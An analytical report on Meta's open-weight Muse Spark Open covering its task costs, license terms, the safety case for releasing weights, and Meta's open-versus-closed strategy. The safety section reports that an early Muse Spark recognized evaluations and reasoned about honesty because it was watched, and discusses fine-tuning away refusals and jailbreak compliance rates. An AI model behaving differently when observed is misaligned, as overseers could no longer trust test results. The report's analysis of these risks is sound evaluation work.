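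Suppose two models both cost what hosts charge for Muse Spark Open: $1.25 per million tokens of new input, $0.15 for cached input and $4.25 for output. The harness adds 500 tokens of tool results after every call. One model makes 100 calls and writes 1,000 tokens in each. The other writes half as much in total, either because its messages are shorter or because it makes fewer calls.

| | Calls | Tokens per call | Writing and new input | Rereading | Total |
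|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy model | 100 | 1,000 | $0.49 | $1.11 | $1.60 |
| Shorter messages | 100 | 500 | $0.28 | $0.74 | $1.02 |
| Fewer calls | 50 | 1,000 | $0.24 | $0.28 | $0.52 |

The task costs 64 percent as much as with the wordy model if the messages are shorter. It costs 32 percent as much if the model makes half as many calls, because the history is shorter and reread less often. Muse Spark Open actually costs 42 percent as much as GLM 5.3, which is between those two figures. It may therefore write shorter messages and finish in fewer steps, though differences in the price or use of cached input could also explain this.

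Costs per task, like scores, can be compared only within the same version of the index. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in July, less than half its October figure. The firm made the agent tasks harder between July and October, and harder tasks tend to take more steps.

Hosted copies of Muse Spark Open also write faster, at 102 tokens per second against GLM 5.3's 67. If GLM 5.3 needs 20,000 tokens for a task, it takes about five minutes to write them. Muse Spark Open's output is shorter, so it would write 10,000 tokens for the same task in just over a minute and a half.

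Whether the savings are worth the lower scores depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose a company has 100 coding tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, and each costs as much to run as the average task in the index. Muse Spark Open would attempt them all for $84 and fail about 24. GLM 5.3 would cost $201 and fail about 16. By choosing GLM 5.3, the company would pay about $16 for each additional success, which is a good deal if a programmer would otherwise spend half an hour on the problem.

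The company could also rerun the 24 failed tasks with Muse Spark Open for another $20. If a third of those attempts succeeded, the company would match GLM 5.3's first-attempt result for about half the price. But this works only when automatic tests catch the failures. Otherwise someone has to check all 100 results by hand, which would probably cost more than either model.

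## What the license allows and forbids

The Muse Model License lets most companies use Muse Spark Open for free, even in products they sell. They have to display a label and follow Meta's acceptable use rules, and large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Meta. Because of these conditions, and because Meta kept the training data private, the model has open weights but isn't open source.

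### Open source and open weights

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software. The definition has ten criteria, and OSI must review a license before adding it to its approved list (Robertson, 2026, *How do open source licenses work, and what do they leave out?*). Under the first criterion, the license can't stop anyone from "selling or giving away the software". Others forbid discrimination against groups of people or fields of work, so a license that excluded arms manufacturers would fail.

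The software definition fits AI models awkwardly. A programmer with a program's source code can read it, change a line and rebuild the program. Nobody can read 816 billion weights that way, and rebuilding them would require the training data. In October 2024 OSI therefore published a separate definition for AI. It keeps the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and requires the developer to provide the weights, the code that trained and runs the system, and enough information about the training data that, in the words IntuitionLabs quotes, "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Developers don't have to publish all of the data, which some free-software advocates consider too lenient. Version 1.0 was still current in November, when OSI published *Open Source AI Salons and What’s Next* (2026).

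An open-weight release can therefore fall short if the developer withholds some of the materials or if the license restricts what people do with them. Muse Spark Open falls short in both ways.

| Condition | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|
| Weights | Published, in 16-bit and 4-bit versions |
| Code to run the model | Published |
| Code that trained the model | Not published, though Meta supports further training |
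| Detailed information about training data | Not published |
| Anyone may modify the model | Yes |
| Anyone may use it for any purpose | No, Meta bars some uses |
| Anyone may sell it | No, large hosts need Meta's agreement |

The support for TorchTitan is easy to mistake for training code, but developers can't use it to retrace how Meta produced the weights.

The nearest thing to a data disclosure is Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form that the EU's AI Act requires. It covers the first, closed Muse Spark, which Meta put on the EU market on April 8. It gives the amount of training data only as a range for each type, such as text or images. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, graded the summary in July. Its *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the summary 72 out of 100 for transparency and 48 for usefulness. Even a perfect score wouldn't satisfy OSI, because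 nobody could build an equivalent model from size ranges.

Meta's announcement consistently calls the model "open-weight". Others have been looser. In August, Constellation Research wrote that Muse Spark 1.2 would "go open source".

The AI Act exempts some free and open-source models from part of its paperwork, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines don't treat a license as free and open-source if it requires a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. That requirement alone would probably disqualify Muse Spark Open from the exemption.

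### The main terms

Meta describes the license in one sentence, which says it has "limited commercial terms". *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) gives a fuller summary, as does Lambert, and the two agree on most points.

Riley reports that developers can adapt the model and ship it in their own software without paying a fee. Lambert adds that companies can use it for internal research and applications. They can also distribute modified copies, at least under the same license, as Unsloth did.

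Products built on the model must display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open". Riley and Aleinikov both give this wording. Lambert gives "Built with Muse", which is probably shorthand. A visible label is more demanding than an ordinary attribution notice. NVIDIA's Open Model License, for instance, requires a company that distributes the model to include one line of credit in a text file, which few customers will open.

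Users also have to agree to an acceptable use policy, which Riley reports rules out military and critical infrastructure uses. Meta's policies for its older Llama models had similar bans, and those applied to the *operation* of critical infrastructure. If the new policy uses the same wording, a power company could use the model to draft its newsletter but not to control the grid. A ban on all use by such companies would rule out both.

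According to Lambert, all of these conditions also apply to the model's outputs and to derivative models, such as fine-tuned or quantized copies. The extension to outputs is the most unusual part. It could affect someone who has never downloaded the weights and has only received text the model generated.

Neither summary covers how the license can end or whether it applies everywhere, and both are worth checking before a company builds on the model. Meta could terminate its Llama licenses if a user broke the rules, and the user then had to delete the model. For Llama 3.2 and Llama 4, Meta also withheld the rights to multimodal models from individuals and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Muse Spark Open is multimodal too, so a European company has particular reason to look for a similar clause. Fernandez, who writes for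 a Paris web agency, mentions no regional ban but advises having a lawyer check the intended use before development starts.

### The $20 million threshold

The two summaries conflict on who needs a separate agreement. Riley says any company needs one if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert says companies deploying the model need one if they make more than $20 million a month across their entire business, or $240 million a year.

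Neither version is simply stricter than the other:

| Company | Yearly revenue | Riley's version | Lambert's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small host | $10 million | Free | Free |
| Specialist host | $100 million | Needs agreement | Free |
| Seller of a coding product | $500 million | Free | Needs agreement |
| Large cloud company | $50 billion | Needs agreement | Needs agreement |

Riley's version has more support. Aleinikov also limits the requirement to "model-as-a-service businesses" above $20 million. Lambert's own explanation fits it too, since he says developers set such thresholds to get a share of the revenue when other companies resell inference. A rule that covered a software company for using the model inside its product would go well beyond that purpose.

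The accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Riley's $20 million seems to refer to the company's total revenue, not just what it earns from hosting this model, and Lambert may mean the same thing by "across their entire business". The monthly period is harder to reconcile. It may come from confusion with the license for Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, which required products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

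On this evidence, the rule is most likely a revenue threshold of $20 million in 12 months that applies only to hosts. But both summaries paraphrase the clause, and only the license file stored with the weights on Hugging Face is binding. A specialist host with $100 million in revenue, or a software company with $500 million, would take a real risk by relying on either summary.

### Four users

Suppose a hospital installs the 4-bit version on its own server to summarize patient records. Lambert says that internal applications are allowed, and the hospital isn't selling the model, so it should owe Meta nothing even if its revenue is in the hundreds of millions. The label is unlikely to matter for a tool that only staff use, though it might for a chatbot on the hospital's website.

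The acceptable use policy is a bigger concern, because the US government counts health care as a critical infrastructure sector. If the ban covers only operating such infrastructure, the hospital should be able to use the model to summarize records, but not to let an agent manage the backup power supply. If it covers the whole sector, the hospital can't use the model at all. Meta probably doesn't intend the second reading, since it would also exclude a great many ordinary businesses, including banks and farms, but the hospital's lawyers would still want to see the wording.

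A startup with $5 million in revenue can build a coding agent on the model and charge for it without paying Meta, but it has to display the label. It should also put Meta's restrictions into its customer contracts, since a defense contractor might otherwise buy the product and use it for a weapons program.

The license could become a problem for the startup as it grows. Riley distinguishes between shipping the model inside your own software and selling it as a hosted service, but an online coding tool has features of both. A product with its own editor, tests and monthly subscription looks like software. If the startup later lets customers send any prompt through an API and bills them by the token, it looks much more like a host. Once its revenue passes $20 million, it would want to settle with Meta whether the API counts as hosting before adding it.

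The revenue threshold is meant for cloud companies that resell access to the model. A cloud company with more than $20 million in revenue must reach an agreement with Meta before it sells Muse Spark Open by API, while a smaller one can start right away. If total revenue counts, the requirement applies even when hosting the model is a tiny part of the company's business.

Customers of a host don't need to negotiate the host's agreement themselves, but their other obligations still apply. A startup that gets Muse Spark Open from Together AI, for example, still sells a product built on the model and should expect to show the label.

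**Training another model on the outputs**

Developers often train a smaller model on thousands of worked examples written by a strong one. Suppose a university laboratory collects 100,000 solved programming problems from Muse Spark Open, trains a small model on them and wants to publish the model under Apache 2.0.

Apache 2.0 would let anyone use the new model for anything, including military work. If Meta's conditions also cover models trained on the outputs, the laboratory has no such permission to grant, and it may also need to label the new model. Lambert says the terms leave "legal ambiguity" over whether it is safe to use Muse Spark Open for synthetic data at all. A cautious laboratory could keep its model internal, publish it under Meta's terms, or generate the examples with something else. NVIDIA's license avoids at least part of this problem because NVIDIA claims no ownership of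 outputs.

Meta has been stricter and clearer in the past. Its licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using outputs to improve other large language models. From Llama 3.1 on, Meta allowed this use but required the name of any model distributed as a result to begin with "Llama", a rule that developers disliked but understood.

### Compared with other licenses

Muse Glimmer, which Meta opened two months earlier, has the much simpler Apache 2.0 license. Users can sell, modify and redistribute the model as long as they include the license, keep the existing notices and say which files they changed. They also get a license to any patents that the contributors hold on the material. Baseten says these rights are also subject to a usage policy, which isn't part of the standard Apache text. The license meets OSI's standard for open-source software, but it doesn't by itself make Glimmer open-source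 AI, which also depends on information about the training data.

Llama's license is a closer precedent. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), developers could use, copy, change and distribute the models, and products had to display "Built with Llama". Companies needed Meta's permission only if their products had more than 700 million monthly users, a clause that Meta kept for Llama 4. This clause affected perhaps a dozen companies, most of them direct competitors of Meta. The new threshold affects far more companies but, if Riley is right, only in one line of business.

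| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | Hosts above $20 million in revenue, according to Riley | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer | Nobody | No |
| Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Yes |
| GLM 5.3 | Companies above $10 billion in revenue, apparently | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | Similar $20 million threshold | Not reported |

The entries for the two Chinese models follow Aleinikov, who describes GLM 5.3's license as "practically MIT" for companies below $10 billion. The MIT license requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. GLM 5.3's threshold is 500 times Muse Spark Open's, so almost every specialist host can sell GLM 5.3 without asking Z.ai. Kimi K3's terms seem closer to Meta's.

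Meta's license is therefore not unusually strict, though it differs from typical Chinese licenses. GLM 5.3 scores higher than Muse Spark Open on the Intelligence Index and has fewer license conditions, so Meta must compete on cost, tool use and the model's American origin.

### Lambert's objection to custom licenses

Lambert thinks the license is more likely than anything else to hold Muse Spark Open back. He calls complex, non-standard terms "an unnecessary strategic risk" for developers trying to win users back, as Meta is after Llama. In his view, the license combines nearly every restriction that open-model developers have introduced in recent years.

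The risk comes partly from the legal work a custom license requires. A company that has approved Apache 2.0 once can approve the next Apache model in minutes, but a custom license needs a fresh reading and another check whenever the product changes. A lawyer who can't tell whether the outputs are safe to train on may say no. Standard alternatives exist even for models. The *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0* covers weights and any data, documentation and software released with them, and lets users deal in all of it "without restriction".

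Lambert concedes that licenses haven't so far decided which models people adopt. He also reports that Western models get much more use than Chinese models of similar size and performance. He is arguing about a risk that may grow, and no measured loss of users supports his argument yet.

Meta can defend the license first as a source of income. Training a model is expensive, and once the weights are public, hosts can sell access without having paid for the training. A revenue threshold lets Meta collect from the larger hosts while individuals and small companies use the model for free. This is practical because large hosts are few and advertise what they sell, whereas charging every user would require Meta to find them all.

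The second argument is that the acceptable use policy gives Meta a legal way to act against misuse. Meta can demand that a company stop a forbidden use, or ask a host to cut off a customer. This gives Meta some power over a business with assets and a reputation, but very little over a criminal who runs a downloaded copy in private. Someone willing to commit fraud won't worry about breaking a license. The policy can therefore supplement technical safeguards but is a poor substitute for them.

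The argument from income seems stronger, but it supports only the clause on hosts. Meta doesn't need a product label or conditions on outputs to charge cloud companies. GLM 5.3's license suggests that a developer can keep a commercial threshold and otherwise stay close to a standard license. A similar license would still let Meta charge the large hosts, and would remove most of the uncertainty for the startup and the university laboratory.

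### How far Meta can enforce the terms

The label requirement is the easiest term to check and apparently the one people ignore most often. Meta required a label for Llama and Moonshot tried to require one for Kimi, but Lambert says "almost no one complies". He expects many users to ignore the Muse license too, and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

Private use is much harder to detect. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta said this was unauthorized and violated its policy. It could have closed the researchers' account if the model had been hosted, but it had no way to take back the weights.

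Even when Meta finds a violation, it may be unclear what law the user has broken. US courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licenses through copyright, notably in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008. But US copyright requires a human author, and an algorithm sets a model's weights, so a court might decide that nobody holds a copyright in them. The OpenMDW license avoids this uncertainty by granting whatever copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights exist. A developer that wants to restrict users, however, needs a court to uphold at least one of those rights or a contract.

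A contract binds only those who agree to it, so the gated download on Hugging Face has some legal value because Meta can show who requested access. Meta would have a weaker case against someone who copied the files from a colleague, and an even weaker one against a developer who trained on a public dataset without knowing that part of it was generated by Muse Spark Open. No court has ruled on the Muse license yet.

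The terms will probably have the most effect on companies that would comply without being sued. A large cloud company won't risk its relationship with Meta to avoid a negotiation, and a hospital's lawyers will read the acceptable use policy whether or not Meta is likely to check. Small developers have less to lose and are harder to find, and many will probably never read the license.

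## Whether the weights were safe to release

Meta says Muse Spark Open met its safety thresholds for release. The public evidence better supports the narrower claim that the release gave little help to people planning deliberate harm, because the weights of more capable Chinese models were already available. Five months earlier, Wang had said that the first Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release because of safety checks.

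### What changes once weights are public

When a company finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model, it can fix the flaw for every user at once or take the model offline. Meta can publish a corrected version of Muse Spark Open, but nobody has to install it. Meta can't recall the original, because other companies already host copies. Anyone whose computer has enough memory can download and start Unsloth's version with a single command.

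A download also comes without the provider's guardrails. The model card, quoted by Lambert, recommends "additional guardrails suited to the specific use case". A careful business may add them, but someone who wants help with a crime won't.

Guardrails limit how often a person can try as well as how often a try succeeds. If a harmful request gets through with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

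$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Suppose a model answers 2 percent of harmful requests and a host's filter blocks 95 percent of those answers, so $q$, the chance that one attempt gets an answer, is 0.1 percent. If the host closes the account after ten attempts, the user's total chance of getting an answer is 1 percent. A local copy has no host filter or attempt limit, so $q$ is 2 percent and the chance after 200 attempts is 98 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time. Still, the same refusal rate prevents misuse much better on a hosted model than on a downloaded one.

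People with a copy can also change the model. Researchers have repeatedly found that further training can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes as a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning. Muse Spark Open's size makes training expensive, but once one person has paid for it, they can share the altered copy with others. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore needs to know what the model could do if it refused nothing.

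### From "not suitable" in May to release in October

In an interview released on May 13, 2026, Wang said Muse Spark had triggered safety checks that made it "not suitable for open sourcing". Meta's April account of the model suggests that the problem was chemical and biological risk. In cybersecurity and loss of control, Meta reported that Muse Spark lacked the autonomous ability or hazardous tendencies required for the company's threat scenarios. For biological and chemical weapons, Meta instead cited the model's strong refusals, which it credited to filtered training data, safety post-training and guardrails around the model.

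Those safeguards don't all work equally well after a release. Filtering the training data lasts best, because the model never learned the material that was removed. The effects of post-training are in the weights, but others can undo them. Guardrails run on Meta's servers and aren't released with the weights. If Muse Spark needed all three to pass, Meta could reasonably host the model and still decline to publish it.

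On August 10, three months after the interview, Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The release took a little over nine weeks, and the extra safety training may account for some of that time.

Muse Spark 1.2 is more capable than the first model, so it can't have passed by being too weak to be dangerous. Meta must have improved the safeguards, measured the risk differently or accepted more of it. Meta attributes the result to added post-training, which is meant to make up for the missing guardrails, but further training can weaken its effect.

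In the meantime, Meta had also renamed its safety framework and may have changed its contents, and Chinese developers had released Kimi K3 on July 16 and GLM 5.3 on August 18. Either development could have made the release easier to justify. Meta's announcement doesn't mention the decision in May or cite the Chinese models as a reason.

### Meta's framework and its thresholds

Meta evaluated the open model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which appears to succeed its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and may differ in the details. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* introduced the earlier framework on April 8, the day the first Muse Spark came out. That framework covers catastrophic outcomes in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop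 it.

The process in the April framework has five steps:

1. Meta's staff and outside experts write threat scenarios, which are specific ways a catastrophe could happen. They distinguish between attackers with high and low skill, and between states and other groups.
2. Meta tests the model, typically before adding safeguards. It gives the model tools and a harness, to find the most it could do.
3. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign a risk level: critical, high, or moderate or lower.
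4. Meta adds safeguards and assesses the residual risk, meaning what remains once they are in place.
5. Either of the two officials can approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards.

The risk levels depend on uplift, meaning how much the model would help someone carry out a threat scenario. In the first version of the framework, from February 2025, a high-risk model gave significant uplift and a critical one uniquely enabled the scenario. Meta said it would keep a high-risk model internal until safeguards brought the risk down to moderate, and would stop developing a critical one. In the April version, the level depends on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. This leaves room for judgment, because experts who agree on the test scores may still disagree about what counts as substantial.

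The framework uses the same risk levels for open and hosted models, but its fourth step requires Meta to assess a model's risk in its planned setting. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents lowers the residual risk of a hosted model but not that of downloaded weights. The same model can therefore be moderate risk when hosted and high risk when its weights are released, which would fit Wang's statement in May.

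Meta also lists moving from closed to open as an example of a change that requires a model's safety report to be updated promptly. A release with new tools that materially increase a model's dangerous abilities triggers a report too. Outsiders will build such tools for an open-weight model without asking Meta, so a fair test has to allow for harnesses that don't exist yet.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss model card* reports that the larger model, as released, stayed below the company's threshold for high capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI also trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below the threshold. It then ran biology tests on other open models and found that some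 already scored about as well as OpenAI's model on most of them.

The first question is about what happens if someone removes the refusals, and the second is about whether the release adds anything. Meta's announcement doesn't mention tests of either kind. If Meta ran any, the results would be better evidence for its decision than any refusal rate.

Wang has a conflict of interest. He leads the lab that built the model, promoted it as the most capable in the United States, and, as chief AI officer, holds one of the two positions that can approve a release. The framework gives Meta's board an oversight role and has an internal governance team review the company's risk management, but neither group is independent of Meta.

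### The safety results

Meta says Muse Spark Open showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". The announcement gives no numbers and refers readers to the model card. PyTorch calls the model "a top open source choice for safety" without naming the models it beat.

Meta's reports on earlier models show what it measures. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the three risk areas, resistance to misuse, and refusals of harmless requests. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the same risk areas and has a section on adversarial robustness, which is how well the model's behavior holds up when people try to get around it. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a variant of the first model, includes a comparison with rivals from early 2026. The first four rows below give the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.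 MASK measures honesty under pressure to lie.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER (biology) | 98.0 | 74.7 | 95.4 | 61.5 |
| Chemical Agent | 99.4 | 88.4 | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Severe Cybermisuse | 99.6 | 99.0 | 94.9 | 98.6 |
| Social Engineering | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 86.9 |
| MASK (honesty) | 89.1 | 90.3 | 82.4 | 44.1 |

The four refusal tests show the biggest differences in biology, where Muse Spark failed to refuse 2 percent of the requests and GPT-5.4 failed to refuse about 25 percent. These scores are for the first, closed Muse Spark, and Muse Spark Open could do better or worse. Meta partly credited the first model's refusals to guardrails, so the model might have refused fewer requests if it had been tested with its weights alone.

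For open weights, the tests of ability matter more. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Both versions of Muse Spark scored around 50 percent, about the same as GPT-5.4. In 2025, expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. Making a weapon also takes equipment, materials and practice, so a test score overstates what a novice could do with the model. But the scores suggest that the first Muse Spark's safety in biology depended on refusals, and that filtering the training data had left a lot of knowledge in place.

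Some other tests are of little use for judging any model. On WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks, all five models in Meta's comparison scored between 89.8 and 91.1 percent. Models with such similar scores could still differ greatly in their ability to break into a network.

Refusals of harmless requests must be measured separately, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score in the first four rows. Suppose 1 in 1,000 biology questions is dangerous, and a model refuses 98 percent of the dangerous questions and 5 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 questions, it would refuse 98 dangerous ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98 percent of its refusals would go to students and researchers. Extra safety training can easily increase refusals of harmless questions, so a higher refusal score isn't an improvement by itself.

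*Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's model card for the small open-weight model it released in August, rates that model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Muse Spark Open presumably needed a similar rating to be released, but it is far larger, so Glimmer's rating is weak evidence about Spark's risk.

Meta also promised a full evaluation report "soon", but none seems to have appeared by early December, seven weeks after the release. A late report does less damage for a hosted model, because the company can still act on criticism. Anyone who finds a serious gap in Meta's tests of Muse Spark Open will find it after the weights have spread. The model card reduces the problem, but a report would normally give more detail about how Meta ran the tests and why it considered the safeguards sufficient.

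### Tests by outsiders

No government institute or outside research group appears to have published a safety evaluation of Muse Spark Open. The independent results so far, such as those from Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, measure its performance.

Irregular, an outside security company, tested the first Muse Spark as part of a collaboration with Meta. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes two sets of private tests. One has short tasks in network attacks, finding and exploiting software flaws, and avoiding detection, and the other has realistic operations with several stages. Irregular found that the model had solid basic knowledge of cybersecurity.

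Meta's April finding that Muse Spark lacked the autonomous ability for the company's cyber scenarios is probably the most out-of-date result, and it may not apply to Muse Spark 1.2. The newer model is much better at agent work than its predecessor, and a long cyberattack requires many of the same abilities as a long programming task: running commands, reading errors and trying again.

Another test, PropensityBench, measures how often models take harmful actions when they have the means. It gives a model simulated tools, some of them dangerous, and adds pressure such as limited resources. For example, the model might be able to finish a job by overriding an industrial safety warning. The benchmark has 5,874 scenarios and 6,648 tools across cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD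 Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Muse Spark took harmful actions less often than the leading models of the time. This is reassuring about accidents with an unmodified copy, but it has less bearing on misuse, because someone who wants to cause harm can ask the model to help or retrain it.

Muse Spark Open may also behave better in tests than in use. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, found that a nearly finished version of the first Muse Spark recognized evaluations more often than any other model Apollo had observed. It sometimes reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it. Outsiders can now test whether Muse Spark Open does the same, and they don't need Meta's permission.

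European law may require more testing. As Kitson points out, the AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those that pose systemic risk. The law presumes such risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 42 billion active parameters reaches that threshold at about 40 trillion tokens. Meta's announcement doesn't say how many tokens it used. Above the threshold, a developer has to run adversarial tests and report serious incidents even if the weights are public.

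### What the safety training cost

Lambert estimates that the extra training lowered the Intelligence Index score by about one point, the difference between Muse Spark 1.2 and the open model in October. One point out of 40 is 2.5 percent, and published scores sometimes shift by more than that for other reasons, so the true drop could be zero or a few points.

An average can hide a larger loss in one area. If security tasks made up 3 percent of an index, and a model went from solving 40 percent of them to refusing them all, its total would fall by only 1.2 points, but the loss would matter much more to a company that analyzes malware. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the open model scores 6.5 points below version 1.2. That gap is about six tasks if the benchmark has 89 tasks like its predecessor, so a few refused security tasks could account for most of it. A change in Meta's test settings could also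 account for it.

The small loss of points is good news for users, but it doesn't show that the training worked, because training that barely changed the model would also have lost few points. A better test would compare how often 1.2 and the open model comply with harmful requests when both run without guardrails, then weigh the improvement against the lost points.

### Did the release add much danger?

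Even if Meta's safeguards are weak, the release might have been harmless because similar weights were already public. This is the marginal-risk argument, which compares the world after a release with the world as it would otherwise have been. It has four steps:

1. Models about as capable as Muse Spark Open already have public weights.
2. People who would misuse Muse Spark Open could use those models instead.
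3. The release therefore adds little danger.
4. Its benefits are larger than the danger it adds.

The first premise holds for general ability, since GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 came out months earlier and score five or six points higher on the October index. But the index doesn't measure the dangers at issue. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, concentrates on two: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A model that trails overall can still lead in one of these areas. Muse Spark Open seems unusually good at using outside tools, which could be useful in an attack. OpenAI's comparison of biology scores is the right kind of evidence, and Meta promises similar comparisons in the safety reports described in its framework.

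The second premise is strong for deliberate misuse. GLM 5.3 needs similar hardware and has fewer license conditions. A criminal has no reason to prefer an American model, and Chinese models may refuse less. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around refusals), compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. R1-0528 is now an old model, so the result may not apply to GLM 5.3.

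Accidents are different because the release could expose organizations that would never have used GLM 5.3. A bank that avoids Chinese models, for example, might have used a closed American one whose provider monitors for problems. If it switches to Muse Spark Open and skips the guardrails, it takes on a new risk. This case is more than theoretical, since Lambert observes that Western open models get far more use than comparable Chinese ones. The harm would usually be a deleted database or a leaked file, which is much less severe than the catastrophes in Meta's framework.

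Critics of the third step object that every developer can make the same argument. If each new open model is only 5 percent more capable than the last, no single release adds much, but after ten releases the best public model is 63 percent more capable. This is a serious problem for a policy of approving every small step, but it applies only weakly to Muse Spark Open, which was less capable than the best public model when it was released. The objection that a release can't be reversed also applies only weakly, because the Chinese weights can't be recalled either, and Meta could not have made them unavailable by withholding its own.

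The fourth step is hard because the same reasoning that lowers the estimated danger of the release also lowers its estimated benefits. If attackers can already get most of what Muse Spark Open offers from GLM 5.3, programmers can too. Meta adds a cheaper model for many tasks, an American option for organizations that want one, and new material for safety research. The research material could be valuable, since researchers can test how well the added safety training holds up in a model closely related to the closed Muse Spark 1.3.

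Meta also makes a more ambitious argument, that wide access makes people safer even when it gives them new abilities. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and warns against leaving superintelligence to a few institutions. The argument is most convincing in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because one group could start an outbreak in days and others couldn't use the model to produce a vaccine that quickly.

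The marginal-risk argument makes this release defensible with respect to deliberate misuse, though the main uncertainty is about biology and cyber abilities that the general index doesn't capture. The argument can't establish whether the Chinese weights were already too dangerous, and it wouldn't justify opening a model well ahead of them, such as the closed Muse Wonder. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes tiered decisions based on a model's capability and the safeguards that exist at the time. It also recommends that specialist agencies work with AI safety institutes on the evaluations. Under Meta's framework, outside experts can advise, but the company decides when a model is safe to publish.

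## Why Meta opened an older model and kept its best ones closed

Meta's best models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, are available only through Meta's own services. On October 15, Meta published the weights of a model from a ten-week-old product that already had a newer version on sale. Alexandr Wang gives safety and capabilities as the reasons for this split. It also makes commercial sense, because Meta can charge for its best model while a free one attracts developers. But there is no public evidence so far that those developers become paying customers.

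### Trailing models, small models and flagships

Muse Spark Open is a trailing model, meaning that Meta built the parent model as a product, sold access to it, and published the weights after a better model had come out.

Muse Glimmer is a small model that Meta made to be open. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) describes it as optimized for agents that run all the time on a Mac or PC with one consumer GPU. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, training the small model to imitate the large one. With Llama, by contrast, Meta opened the best models it released.

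Opening an older model costs Meta little. Glimmer needed its own training run, but Meta had already trained and sold Muse Spark 1.2, so the main new expenses were safety post-training and work on software for running the model. Meta also gives up less revenue than it would by opening its best model, because customers who need a more capable model can still buy the successor.

The drawback is that Meta exposes more of its current technology. Muse Spark Open shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta still sells. An attacker can use the open weights to search for prompts that get past the model's refusals, then try them on 1.3, where some may also work.

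### From Llama to a closed model

In a 2024 post about Llama, Mark Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). He also argued that opening the models cost Meta little because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. But a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta released the first Muse Spark in April 2026 with closed weights.

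The Decoder attributes the decision to Meta's need to start recouping its enormous spending on infrastructure and researchers. Meta's models have also improved. On the version of the Intelligence Index in use that month, Muse Spark scored 52, while the two Llama 4 models had scored 18 and 13 a year earlier. Few customers would have paid much for Llama 4, so Meta lost little by giving it away. It would have lost more by opening a model that could compete with paid ones.

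*Life After Llama* called the change "a significant loss for the developer community". In *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1*, published in July, Osmani defended the closed release as reasonable given competitive, safety and regulatory pressures, but hoped Meta would reconsider. He suggested "a slightly-behind open release alongside the closed flagship", and Meta did almost exactly that three months later. Meta may already have been planning something similar, since Wang had said in April that there were "plans to open-source future versions".

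### The evidence that it was Muse Spark 1.2

Meta doesn't name the parent model of Muse Spark Open in its announcement, but the file name of the promotional image on its page includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights", which suggests that the parent is Muse Spark 1.2.

Other evidence supports this. PyTorch names 1.2 in the title of its post and writes that the model builds on Meta's August release. Lambert also points out that when Meta released Glimmer, Wang wrote on X that the company was preparing to open 1.2.

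The open model shares its base with 1.3, which is compatible with this because Meta can post-train the same base more than once. Meta has not released 1.3's post-training.

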